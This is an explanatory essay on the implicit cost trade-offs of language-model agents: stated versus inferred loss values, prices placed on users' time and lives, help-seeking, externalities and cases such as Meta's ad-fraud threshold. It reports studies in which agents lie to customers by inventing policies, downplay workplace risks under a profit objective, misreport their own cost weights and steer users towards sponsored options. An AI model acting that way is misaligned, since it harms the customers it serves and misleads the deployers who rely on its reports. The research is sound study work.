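There is some evidence that this kind of estimate can match a known answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained an open model to each of two levels of aversion to financial risk. A closely related estimator accurately recovered both levels from choices that the model had not seen in training.

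One weakness of the method is that a model may not act on the probability it states. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10 percent, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5 percent. Averaging five separate answers instead of using one changed it by less than 2 percent. These checks deal with random error, but if a model consistently stated lower probabilities than it acted on, the method would overestimate how bad the model considers a miss.

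### What the models' decisions implied

The experiment covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The four model configurations were GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also asked each model for its cost ratios, once for the condition in general and once for individual patients. They then calculated how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, gave the decision the model had made.

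| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for each patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions, so some of the self-reports did worse than chance. In these reports, the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. Llama was a partial exception, because the loss values it reported for each patient explained its decisions almost as well as the inferred ones.

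The comparison favours the inferred costs because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to these decisions. Their question was also about what the costs *should* be, so a model could have given a sensible answer about medicine without describing its own behaviour. A hospital that relied on the answer would be misled either way.

A high match doesn't show that a model weighs costs carefully. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which implies a near-zero cost of deferring, and a model that always defers would match that implied cost perfectly.

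The inferred costs also depended on the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own earlier probability estimate to the request for a decision, the models deferred less, so their implied cost of deferring rose, even though the patients and the stakes were the same. Their decisions also became much more consistent, matching the newly inferred costs in 85 to 100 percent of cases. An implied loss value therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt, so an audit that uses one would have to test the agent as deployed.

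### Telling a model what errors cost

A deployer who dislikes an agent's implied costs can write different ones into the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried several sets of costs and re-estimated the ratios from the new decisions. The ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to get close, defined as moving 80 to 120 percent of the way. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

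Ratios moved away from the target in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25 percent with minimal reasoning, and more often for DeepSeek. This happened more often to the ratio of misses to false alarms, which a deployer is most likely to care about, than to the ratio for deferring.

Yamin and colleagues then looked at whether the models had failed to adopt the costs or were behaving erratically. They predicted how much each prompt would reduce losses if the model fully adopted the stated costs, and these predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions. When they instead used the costs the model appeared to have adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. Most of the shortfall therefore came from models behaving as if they had been given somewhat different costs.

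Smaller and older models do worse. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models descriptions of 768 patients and asked whether each had a high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts stated cost ratios from 1:20 to 20:1 in three wordings. A model should answer "high" more often when misses cost more, and "low" more often when false alarms cost more. In the main comparison, only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording shifted correctly in both cases, and these were the larger models with the original wording.

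In most of the other combinations, a bigger number pushed the answers the same way whichever error it described. One Qwen model moved towards "low" as the prompt made a missed diagnosis more serious. Liu and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activity which error the prompt had made more serious, so the models had encoded the information but mostly failed to use it in their answers. The models answered in one word without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to models that work through the calculation.

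Liu and colleagues also ran the models with no costs in the prompt, and all four tended to answer "high". The larger Llama flagged 93 percent of the patients with diabetes and 53 percent of those without it. The smaller Qwen flagged 98 and 72 percent. A clinic that installed either model without specifying costs would adopt a policy on false alarms that nobody there had discussed.

### Prices for time, discomfort and lives

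Personal assistants make similar trade-offs between their users' money and comfort. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models decide on a user's behalf whether to accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting longer for an appointment. They varied the offer from 10 cents to 1,000 euros and defined a model's price as the amount it accepted half of the time.

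| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food, hungry | Electric shock at half of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
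| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

The six models differed widely, though newer ones have since replaced them. A user who switched from Gemini to Claude would have had each hour of their time valued about 55 times as highly, without being told.

Small edits to the prompt also changed the prices. When the user described the situation in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Mixtral's price rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor. Llama's price was €0.96 when the prompt was in English and over €1,000 when it was in Chinese.

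Every model also undervalued or turned down free money in at least one scenario, and some rejected as much as €1,000 that involved no wait. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, the models often replied that the offer looked suspicious. A refusal may therefore reflect a belief that the offer is a trick rather than a high value placed on the user's time. They did not measure beliefs separately, so their prices combine the value of time with suspicion of the offer.

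The price that models put on an hour of a user's time also depends on where the user lives. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with five newer models, offering between 1 and 25 dollars for a one-hour delay and changing only the user's country. Averaged over the models, the price was 12.20 dollars in Europe and 7.50 dollars in Africa. All five models gave Europe the highest price, and four gave Africa the lowest. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the prices were 6.30 dollars in Europe and 1.10 dollars in Africa. Wording again affected the results, and under one of three phrasings Mistral Large 3 gave the maximum of 25 dollars for all 193 countries.

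For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a country's average income accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in price. One rationale is that a dollar buys more in a poor country and an hour away from work costs less in lost wages. But this pattern also means that an assistant would accept an offer for an African user that it would reject as too low for a European one. He and colleagues take no position on whether it is fairer to adjust prices for income or to keep them the same across countries. The same dispute arises over the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death.

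The best-known estimates of this kind concern lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly showed models two descriptions of the world and asked which they preferred. From the answers they calculated a utility for each outcome, a score for how good the model treats it as being. For outcomes such as a number of people saved in a given country, they fitted the curve

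U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. They could then find how many lives in one country had the same utility as a life in another. To take an invented case, suppose that a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them. One life there would match ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. They also found that larger models answered more consistently and less often preferred A to B and B to C but C to A. They take this as evidence that models have value systems of their own.

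Critics object that the answers depend on how researchers ask. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages, and each model reversed its answer on two to six of them. It excluded DeepSeek from this comparison because that model's answers followed the position of the options. Mazeika and colleagues swap the order of the options and average the results, which removes a mild preference for one position. But if a model always picks the first option, averaging produces an even split that looks like indifference, even though the model's answers don't depend on the outcomes at all.

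Using this curve also means assuming that going from 10 lives saved to 100 is as much of an improvement as going from 100 to 1,000. This may describe the answers well, but it's a strange way to value lives, and the ten-to-one figure depends on it.

Some results are more stable. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) had four models choose between saving a young patient and an old one after the user stated a preference for one of them. If a model responded more strongly to a preference for one patient than for the other, that usually remained true across the ten phrasings tested. When the user stated no preference, Grok 4.1 chose the young patient 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 57 percent of the time.

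These preferences also may not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities in a similar way, then told models that succeeding at a task would bring about an outcome they had ranked high or low. It reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. A lopsided exchange rate is a good reason to test an agent that allocates aid or medical care, but it doesn't reliably predict how the agent would allocate them.

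### When models ask for help

The loss value assigned to asking a person determines how independently an agent acts. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to this value. Seven open-weight models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, a wrong answer earned nothing, and consulting the expert incurred a penalty.

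At the highest charge, 1.5 points, consulting the expert left the model with at most −0.5 points, even when the expert was right. Answering alone earned 0 or 1, so consulting was always worse, regardless of any estimate of the model's confidence. All seven models still consulted, at rates from 20.8 to 94.1 percent. In a shorter test of 46 models, including commercial ones, 16 consulted more than half the time at this charge, even allowing for sampling error.

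Putting correct answers ahead of a high score does not seem to explain the models' behaviour, because it should have led them to consult a better expert more often. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60 to 95 percent, the rate of consulting changed by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. Maximising the score would have meant a rise of 42 to 72 percentage points. In four of the models, introducing a small charge even increased consulting.

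The models could read the numbers. In a separate test, they identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 percent of the time. But when they had to combine an accuracy and a cost to choose the better action, they were right only 58.5 to 69 percent of the time. Giving them the expected score of each action raised this to between 83.4 and 99.7 percent. When You and colleagues added expected scores to real questions, however, the three models they tested this way got worse at answering the questions. The seven models in the main experiment were fairly small and had their reasoning modes switched off.

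*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found the opposite problem in agents that use tools. The benchmark has 156 scenarios in which a user gives an instruction and an agent might act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, a user asks for a tidy Downloads folder, and the agent could move a file to the Trash or delete it permanently. Ten models judged a proposed action in each scenario, then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools.

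Every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 percent of its judgements but only 4.2 percent of the tasks. When judging, a model saw the proposed action and a menu that included asking for permission. When acting, it had to devise the action itself, and it could ask a question, but nothing mentioned permission. Pochampally can't tell which of these differences caused the drop.

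These two experiments used different models, but together they make it hard to believe that a model assigns a fixed penalty to asking. You et al. listed consulting as a numbered option beside every question, and the models often chose it even when it could only hurt them. In *DelegationBench*, the models asked much less once permission to ask was no longer in view. The option's prominence may affect their choices more than the penalty for using it. The format of the question also had a large effect on some models. Across five equivalent ways of asking for a judgement, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of choosing to act varied by 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2.

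### Training models to use the costs they are given

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to correct these failures in six small models. In one case, a student has failed every course so far and a college must decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the student's probability of dropping out is at least 9.1 percent. The models made decisions like this in 20 fields, with the same costs presented in eight ways, including as insurance and as bets.

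Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence was the same. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the action that minimised expected loss. The training aimed only to make each model consistent, not to improve its probabilities.

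After training that included written-out reasoning, three of the larger models misapplied the costs less than 2 percent of the time when the costs were presented in familiar ways. The skill carried over well to new fields but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. On entirely unfamiliar kinds of presentation, three models did worse after training than they had before it, when they were only told to reason step by step.

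The training also included prompts in which one of the costs was replaced with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The right response was to name the missing cost and make no decision. Before training, models answering without reasoning identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85 percent of cases and the others in at least 93 percent.

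Training the models to notice missing costs made them worse at making decisions when both costs were given. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues therefore used two trained models in sequence, one to check that both costs were present and another to decide. For five of the six models, this combination got the whole task right 88 to 99 percent of the time. If a bank told such an agent the cost of missing a fraud but forgot the cost of wrongly freezing an account, the agent would ask for the second cost instead of basing its decision on an invented number. The tests covered only yes-or-no decisions with two costs, which are much simpler than most of what agents do.

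### Whether setting the number controls the agent

Writing a loss value into a prompt influences most models' choices, but by an amount that the deployer can't predict and occasionally in the wrong direction. The loss value has a much stronger effect when ordinary software applies it. You et al. tested this by holding fixed the answers of eight models and an expert model, and letting a simple formula choose between them. The formula scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well when it used a model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so even crude probabilities can be enough.

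Another option is to do the arithmetic first and give the agent a rule. In *DelegationBench*, three models given a written policy chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 percent of the time. A bank might therefore do better with "Ask before sending more than 500 dollars to a new recipient" than with a statement that a missed fraud costs 80 dollars. The rule still implies a cost ratio, but the bank's staff, rather than the agent, have worked out its consequences.

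Formulas and rules cover only the decisions that someone anticipated. An agent makes many other, smaller choices using whatever trade-offs it learned in training. Even when a prompt covers a decision, a deployer who raises a loss value from 80 dollars to 800 has to count how many more accounts the agent freezes to know whether the change had any effect.

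## Costs that fall on someone else

The bank's loss values, 80 dollars for a missed fraud and 5 for a wrongly frozen account, cover only its own costs. A customer whose account it freezes by mistake may miss a rent payment or lose a day's work sorting it out. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party making the choice.

Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the customer 120 dollars on average. The full cost of a false alarm is then 125 dollars. The full cost of a miss stays at 80, assuming that the bank refunds stolen money and the customer loses nothing. If the agent can only freeze the account or let the payment go, its threshold becomes

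125 / (125 + 80) ≈ 61 percent.

The old threshold was 5.9 percent, and the only change is whose costs count. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, each with a 6 percent chance of fraud, freezing them all saved the bank 100 dollars but cost 940 honest customers a total of 112,800 dollars.

The agent can often avoid this conflict by asking the customer, which costs 2 dollars:

| Decision | Bank's costs only | Customers' costs included |
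|---|---|---|
| No asking: freeze above | 5.9% | 61% |
| Asking allowed: ask above | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Asking allowed: freeze above | 60% | 98.4% |

The last figure is the point where 125(1 − p) falls to 2. At a 6 percent chance of fraud, the bank would now rather ask anyway, so its interests and the customer's agree, but they still conflict between 60 and 98.4 percent. If 100 payments each have a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, freezing them all costs the bank 50 dollars and asking about them all costs it 200 dollars, so the bank's agent freezes them. This saves the bank 150 dollars but costs ten honest customers 1,200 dollars in total.

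Leaving out other people's costs can also make an agent too lenient. Suppose the bank doesn't refund customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money, and each scam costs the customer 800 dollars and the bank 10. The bank's own threshold is 5 / 15, or 33 percent. With everyone's costs included, the threshold is 125 / 935, or about 13 percent, so the bank's agent lets through many payments that it should stop.

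### Meta's 95 percent threshold

The second kind of error, where the losses from misses fall on outsiders, is well documented at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Managers there set limits on automated enforcement against advertisers. No language-model agent took part, but the decision has the same form as the bank's. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles from late 2025, which are based on internal documents that Reuters reviewed.

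Meta's software estimates how likely it is that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if the probability is at least 95 percent. Below that, Meta applies a "penalty bid" that makes it more expensive for a likely scammer to win auctions for ad space. The suspect wins fewer auctions, and Meta earns more from each win.

A 95 percent threshold implies that banning an honest advertiser instead of surcharging it does 19 times as much extra harm as surcharging a fraudster instead of banning it. The comparison is with a surcharge because the penalty bids have some of the effect of a ban. If the only alternative to a ban were to do nothing, the threshold would imply that banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business.

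There is some case for a high threshold, since a ban could ruin an honest small business, which is also a cost to an outsider. But among 100 advertisers that each have a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, the rule keeps about 90 fraudsters to spare about 10 honest firms. Whether that trade is reasonable depends mostly on how much the fraudsters take from their victims, and the documents suggest that Meta gave a lot of weight to other things. In 2022 it classified scam ads as a "low severity" user-experience problem. It told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. A small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

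Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement could cost. In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about 135 million dollars. Honest ads blocked by mistake counted towards the limit too. The manager in charge called such limits "revenue guardrails". Unlike a loss value, a cap like this lets the team weigh victims' losses however it likes until it reaches the limit. After that, the team cannot block another scam ad, however much money people would lose to it. For comparison, Meta earned 3.5 billion dollars every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", according to another document.

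Meta expected fines of up to 1 billion dollars, and the same document concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Suppose a company counted only revenue and fines. Let r be the revenue from an advertiser and f the fines the company expects for keeping a fraudster. Banning the advertiser loses r whether or not the advertiser is honest, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × f. The company should ban only if p × f is greater than r, so if f is smaller than r, it should never ban anyone, even when it is certain of fraud. Meta does ban advertisers, so it must count something besides revenue and fines.

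Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. Meta had estimated that 10.1 percent of its 2024 revenue, about 16 billion dollars, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, but Stone called this figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. He said that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that in tests the penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. The drop in revenue makes it less likely that Meta designed the penalty bids to make money.

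The second Reuters article, about advertisers in China, fits this account less well. About 19 percent of Meta's revenue from China came from ads for scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, Meta then asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts everywhere.

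### Counting exposure instead of harm

A company may believe that its cost table already includes harm to others because it has a line for lawsuits and bad publicity. Besanson (2026) gives a worked example of such a table in *SARC*, a framework for turning legal obligations into checks that run while an agent works. In the example, blocking a valid action costs 1 unit of lost output, passing a case to a person costs 5 units of staff time, and missing a violation costs 100 units of "regulatory and reputational exposure".

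Besanson uses these numbers to argue for caution. If a stricter check raises the rate of false alarms from 1 to 5 percent, it adds 4 units of cost per hundred actions, so it is worthwhile if it also prevents more than 0.04 misses per hundred. But the table's cost for a miss covers only the company's exposure and leaves out the harm to the victims of the violation. With a cost of 100 for a miss, and ignoring the option of asking a person, the agent should block an action when the chance of a violation is above 1 percent. If the regulator loses half its staff and the company cuts its exposure to 10, that threshold rises to 9 percent, even though a violation harms its victims as much as before.

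The table also leaves out the cost of false alarms to outsiders, such as a supplier who loses an order. Besanson offers the figures only as an illustration, and the framework protects people mainly through hard rules that no saving can override. It also requires someone to write down how each check trades off one kind of error against another, which at least lets a reader notice whose costs are missing.

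Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, gives a formula for the missing part in the case of security breaches. Companies often give AI systems broad access to their data, and a breach can then harm customers, business partners and others. If p is the probability of a breach and L is the company's own loss from it, the company expects to lose p × L. Let e be the damage to outsiders for each dollar of damage to the company. The expected loss to everyone is then

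(1 + e) × p × L.

For example, if p is 2 percent, L is 5 million dollars and e is 1.5, the company expects to lose 100,000 dollars and everyone together expects to lose 250,000. A safeguard that prevented the breach for 150,000 dollars would be worth buying overall, but the company would lose money on it.

Choi builds this into a model in which a company chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. With illustrative values for a financial firm, and e set to 1, the company chooses a deployment level of 1.84 on the model's scale. That is below the 4 it would choose if breaches did no damage, but well above the best level for everyone, which is about 0.53 by Choi's formulas. The 0.53 figure assumes that somebody also makes the company spend enough on security. If a regulator can limit deployment but not control security spending, the best limit is 0.26, because each system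 in use is less well protected. Choi assumed the values of e and did not measure them, so the figures show how the mechanism works, but a regulator can't use them to set a limit.

### Profit motives in the prompt

So far people have set the loss values, but an agent built on a language model may also infer whose costs matter from a general remark about what the company wants. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this with eight reasoning models, each playing a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning products company. The model reviewed one of three documents and decided, among other things, whether the board needed to know about it.

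Each document described a possible danger and reassurance from an in-house expert. In one, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the threshold for notifying the board. In another, near-accidents clustered on one shift, and the manager attributed this to that shift's good reporting habits. In the third, a cleaning product's eye-irritation score was on the border between two hazard categories, and the expert favoured the milder one.

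So's experiment ran every model on every document 50 times under each of three prompts, for 3,600 trials. One prompt gave no objective. Another gave the model the primary objective of maximising the company's profitability and warned it against both needless escalation and missed risks. The third also gave the profit objective and described what each mistake would cost the company. Without an objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4 percent of trials. This fell to 60.5 percent with the profit objective and to 66.0 percent when the prompt also described the costs. The share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 and 5.4 percentage points, respectively.

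The models identified the risk in more than 99 percent of trials under every prompt, but with the profit objective they rated the same facts as less severe. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to keep an agent's estimates separate from its loss values, because a company's wish for profit has no bearing on how dangerous a shift is for the people working it. So concedes that the severity rating did not distinguish harm to people from harm to the business, and therefore relies more on the recommendations to tell the board.

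The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance 20.7 points more often under the profit objective, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small follow-up by So, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when the model was set to reason at greater length.

The models don't seem to have simply done as the prompt asked. In one test, four models received a range of objectives, without the warning about needless escalation. Telling them to maximise growth or efficiency raised the rate of accepting reassurance by 9.7 points, and even asking for "sound business judgment" raised it by 7.2. If the models were just following directions, an objective about safety should have lowered the rate, but the change was 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An objective that combined profit with safety raised the rate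 by 6.4 points, although this narrowly missed statistical significance. A deployer therefore can't assume that a sentence about safety will cancel out one about profit.

### Agents that deal with customers

In So's experiment, the workers and consumers at risk never spoke to the agent. But a customer-service agent deals directly with the person who will bear the cost, and may have to mislead them to save the company money. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by researchers at four American universities, introduces a test of this called KnownLieBench, with 112 cases from eight areas, including retail refunds, health-insurance claims, rental deposits and debt collection. In 64 cases a written rule entitles the customer to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse.

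A false statement from an agent may be an honest mistake, so the researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and scored only the cases where it answered correctly. The model then handled the customer's request over several turns, using tools to look up the record and grant or deny the request. Another language model played the customer. In one version, the model's private instructions favoured the company's preferred outcome without mentioning lying. In another, the instructions were to deny the claim and invent a reason.

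The table gives the share of scored cases in which selected models lied to a customer who began with little trust in the agent:

| Model | Incentive only | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 87.5% |
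| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

Across all 18 models, the average deception rate was about 24 percent with only an incentive and 69 percent with an instruction to deceive. The models usually lied by making up a company policy, for example that opened packages don't qualify for a refund. Some models behaved well under both sets of instructions, so providers can evidently train models to resist this pressure. Others, such as MiniMax-M2.7, rarely lied when given only an incentive but often lied when told to. With those models, the customer's protection depends on what the deployer writes in a prompt that the customer never sees.

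An agent can steer a customer in subtler ways than lying. Travel sites earn a commission on each booking, and some hotels and airlines pay more than others. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a travel agent's messages favour the site. One language model is told what the site earns and writes a recommendation. Another, playing the traveller, reads it and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the traveller's budget and tastes to determine whether they accept. Liu then repeats the process for the same traveller and trip, replacing the recommendation with a plain list of facts.

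In 143 such pairs, the recommendation raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model, the increase was 3.5 points, which was not significant at that sample size, but a larger run of 270 pairs gave a significant increase of 3.0 points. Liu chose travellers who were near the line between accepting and refusing. They are the easiest to sway, so the effect may be smaller for other travellers. The plain list also contained no sales language, so part of the difference may come from persuasion rather than from the commission.

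Experiments with people suggest that the effect could be much larger. Liu cites two by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a selection where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Participants using a language-model assistant picked a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent for those using an ordinary search page. Most of the assistant's users did not notice the steering.

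### Paying for refusals

A company's contract to operate an AI system can also create an incentive. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, started a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in January 2026. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and Medicare plans to run it until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations, before Medicare agrees to pay. Each company receives a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

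The trial is a response to an externality of its own, since a doctor who orders an unnecessary operation gets the fee while taxpayers bear the cost. But paying for averted spending gives the reviewer a reason to err in the other direction. To use invented figures, suppose the company earns 1,000 dollars for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval, and p is the probability that the treatment is unnecessary. With no penalty for mistakes, the company earns most by refusing everything. If it must pay 4,000 dollars for each wrongful refusal, refusing is profitable when

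1,000 > 4,000 × (1 − p),

which means that p is above 75 percent. But if Medicare discovers only one wrongful refusal in five, the expected penalty falls to 800 dollars, and refusing is profitable again at every probability.

Medicare has added safeguards. A qualified clinician has to review a request before the company refuses it, doctors can resubmit requests or appeal, and the company's pay also depends on the quality of its work. These should help, but most of them, like the penalty in the example, depend on wrongful refusals being discovered. If a patient gives up after a refusal, Medicare saves the same amount whether or not they needed the treatment. A flat fee for each review would remove the reward for refusing, but also the reward for finding waste.

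### Reputation, competition and liability

Companies argue that ignoring other people's costs is bad for business, because customers leave, journalists investigate and courts award damages until the company bears the costs itself. Sometimes they are right. Suppose one in ten of the bank's wrongly frozen customers moves to another bank, and each was worth 600 dollars in future profit. A wrongful freeze then costs the bank an extra 60 dollars on average, and its threshold rises from 5.9 percent to about 45 percent, most of the way to 61 percent.

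Meta's critics and defenders both appeal to this mechanism. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports a warning from Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's efforts against bad advertisers, that scams make people distrust advertising and so reduce its value to every advertiser. Stone argued that Meta fights scams because its users and its legitimate advertisers don't want them. The fall in user reports suggests that such pressure has some effect. But distrust builds up slowly, after Meta has already collected the revenue. Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in about a third of successful scams in the United States, including scams that used no paid ads. Lazarus links that share to more than 50 billion dollars in consumer losses.

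Reputation also depends on people noticing what has happened to them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* varied how much a simulated customer trusted the agent at the start. Among the 11 models that lied most under an incentive, trust made almost no difference to how often they lied, but customers with low trust caught 72 percent of the lies and those with high trust caught 32 percent. The share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18 percent with low trust to about 58 percent with high trust. Real customers may behave differently, but the pattern is plausible, and it means that the people who trust a company most would be harmed the most and complain the least. People who aren't customers, such as a pedestrian near a car in an aggressive driving mode, can't respond by switching to another company.

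Competition can make matters worse. If safeguards are expensive and customers can't see them, a careful company has higher costs but doesn't attract more customers. Choi notes that a company which would be better off without a more powerful AI system may adopt it anyway because its rivals have, and that this could increase the total risk of breaches. Competition also didn't solve the problem at Meta, where an internal review in 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on its platforms than on Google.

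Liability has the most direct effect, because it can make the company pay for the outsider's loss. If the bank had to pay 120 dollars to everyone whose account it wrongly froze, whether under negligence law or a simple compensation rule, its own threshold would be 61 percent without anyone having to persuade it. If only one customer in ten claimed, the expected payment would be 12 dollars and the threshold would be 17.5 percent. The expected payment is likely to fall furthest short of the loss when small losses are spread over many people, because few of them will think 120 dollars is worth a dispute.

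A rule that covers only one kind of mistake can also backfire. Suppose a scam takes 800 dollars from a customer but costs the bank only 80, because the bank refunds only a small part. With everyone's costs counted, the threshold should be 125 / 925, or 13.5 percent, but the bank uses 5.9 percent. If a new law makes the bank refund the full 800 dollars, while a wrongful freeze still costs it only 5, its threshold falls to 0.6 percent. Victims of fraud get their money back, but the agent, which was already freezing too many honest customers, now freezes far more.

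### The duty of loyalty

When a person acts for someone else, the law doesn't rely on incentives alone. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with human ones under American agency law, which governs a person (the agent) who acts on behalf of another (the principal). A human agent has a duty of loyalty, so they must act only for the principal's benefit within the relationship and may not use the position for private gain. If you send someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and they find them for $9,000, they can't bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference.

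Riedl and Desai apply this to a shopping agent. A user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it for $425 and $450. It buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The agent has followed its instructions, and the user may be content, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

This wrong differs from an externality, although the two often occur together. The extra 25 dollars go to the seller and the company, so adding up everyone's gains and losses might show no net loss. The transfer is wrong because the user asked the agent to act for them. A duty of loyalty would require loss values that give full weight to the user's money and none to the company's commission.

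Current agents don't work this way by default. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 puts a deployer's instructions above the user's. That is reasonable when the agent openly represents a shop, which has no obligation to promote a competitor's products, but it is a problem when the user believes the agent is working for them and secret instructions tell it to favour certain sellers. Riedl and Desai therefore want providers to train agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law. Human agents also have a reason to be loyal that software lacks, since a court can make them pay if they aren't. For an AI agent, the company that trained or deployed it would have to pay, and Riedl and Desai consider that question of liability unresolved.

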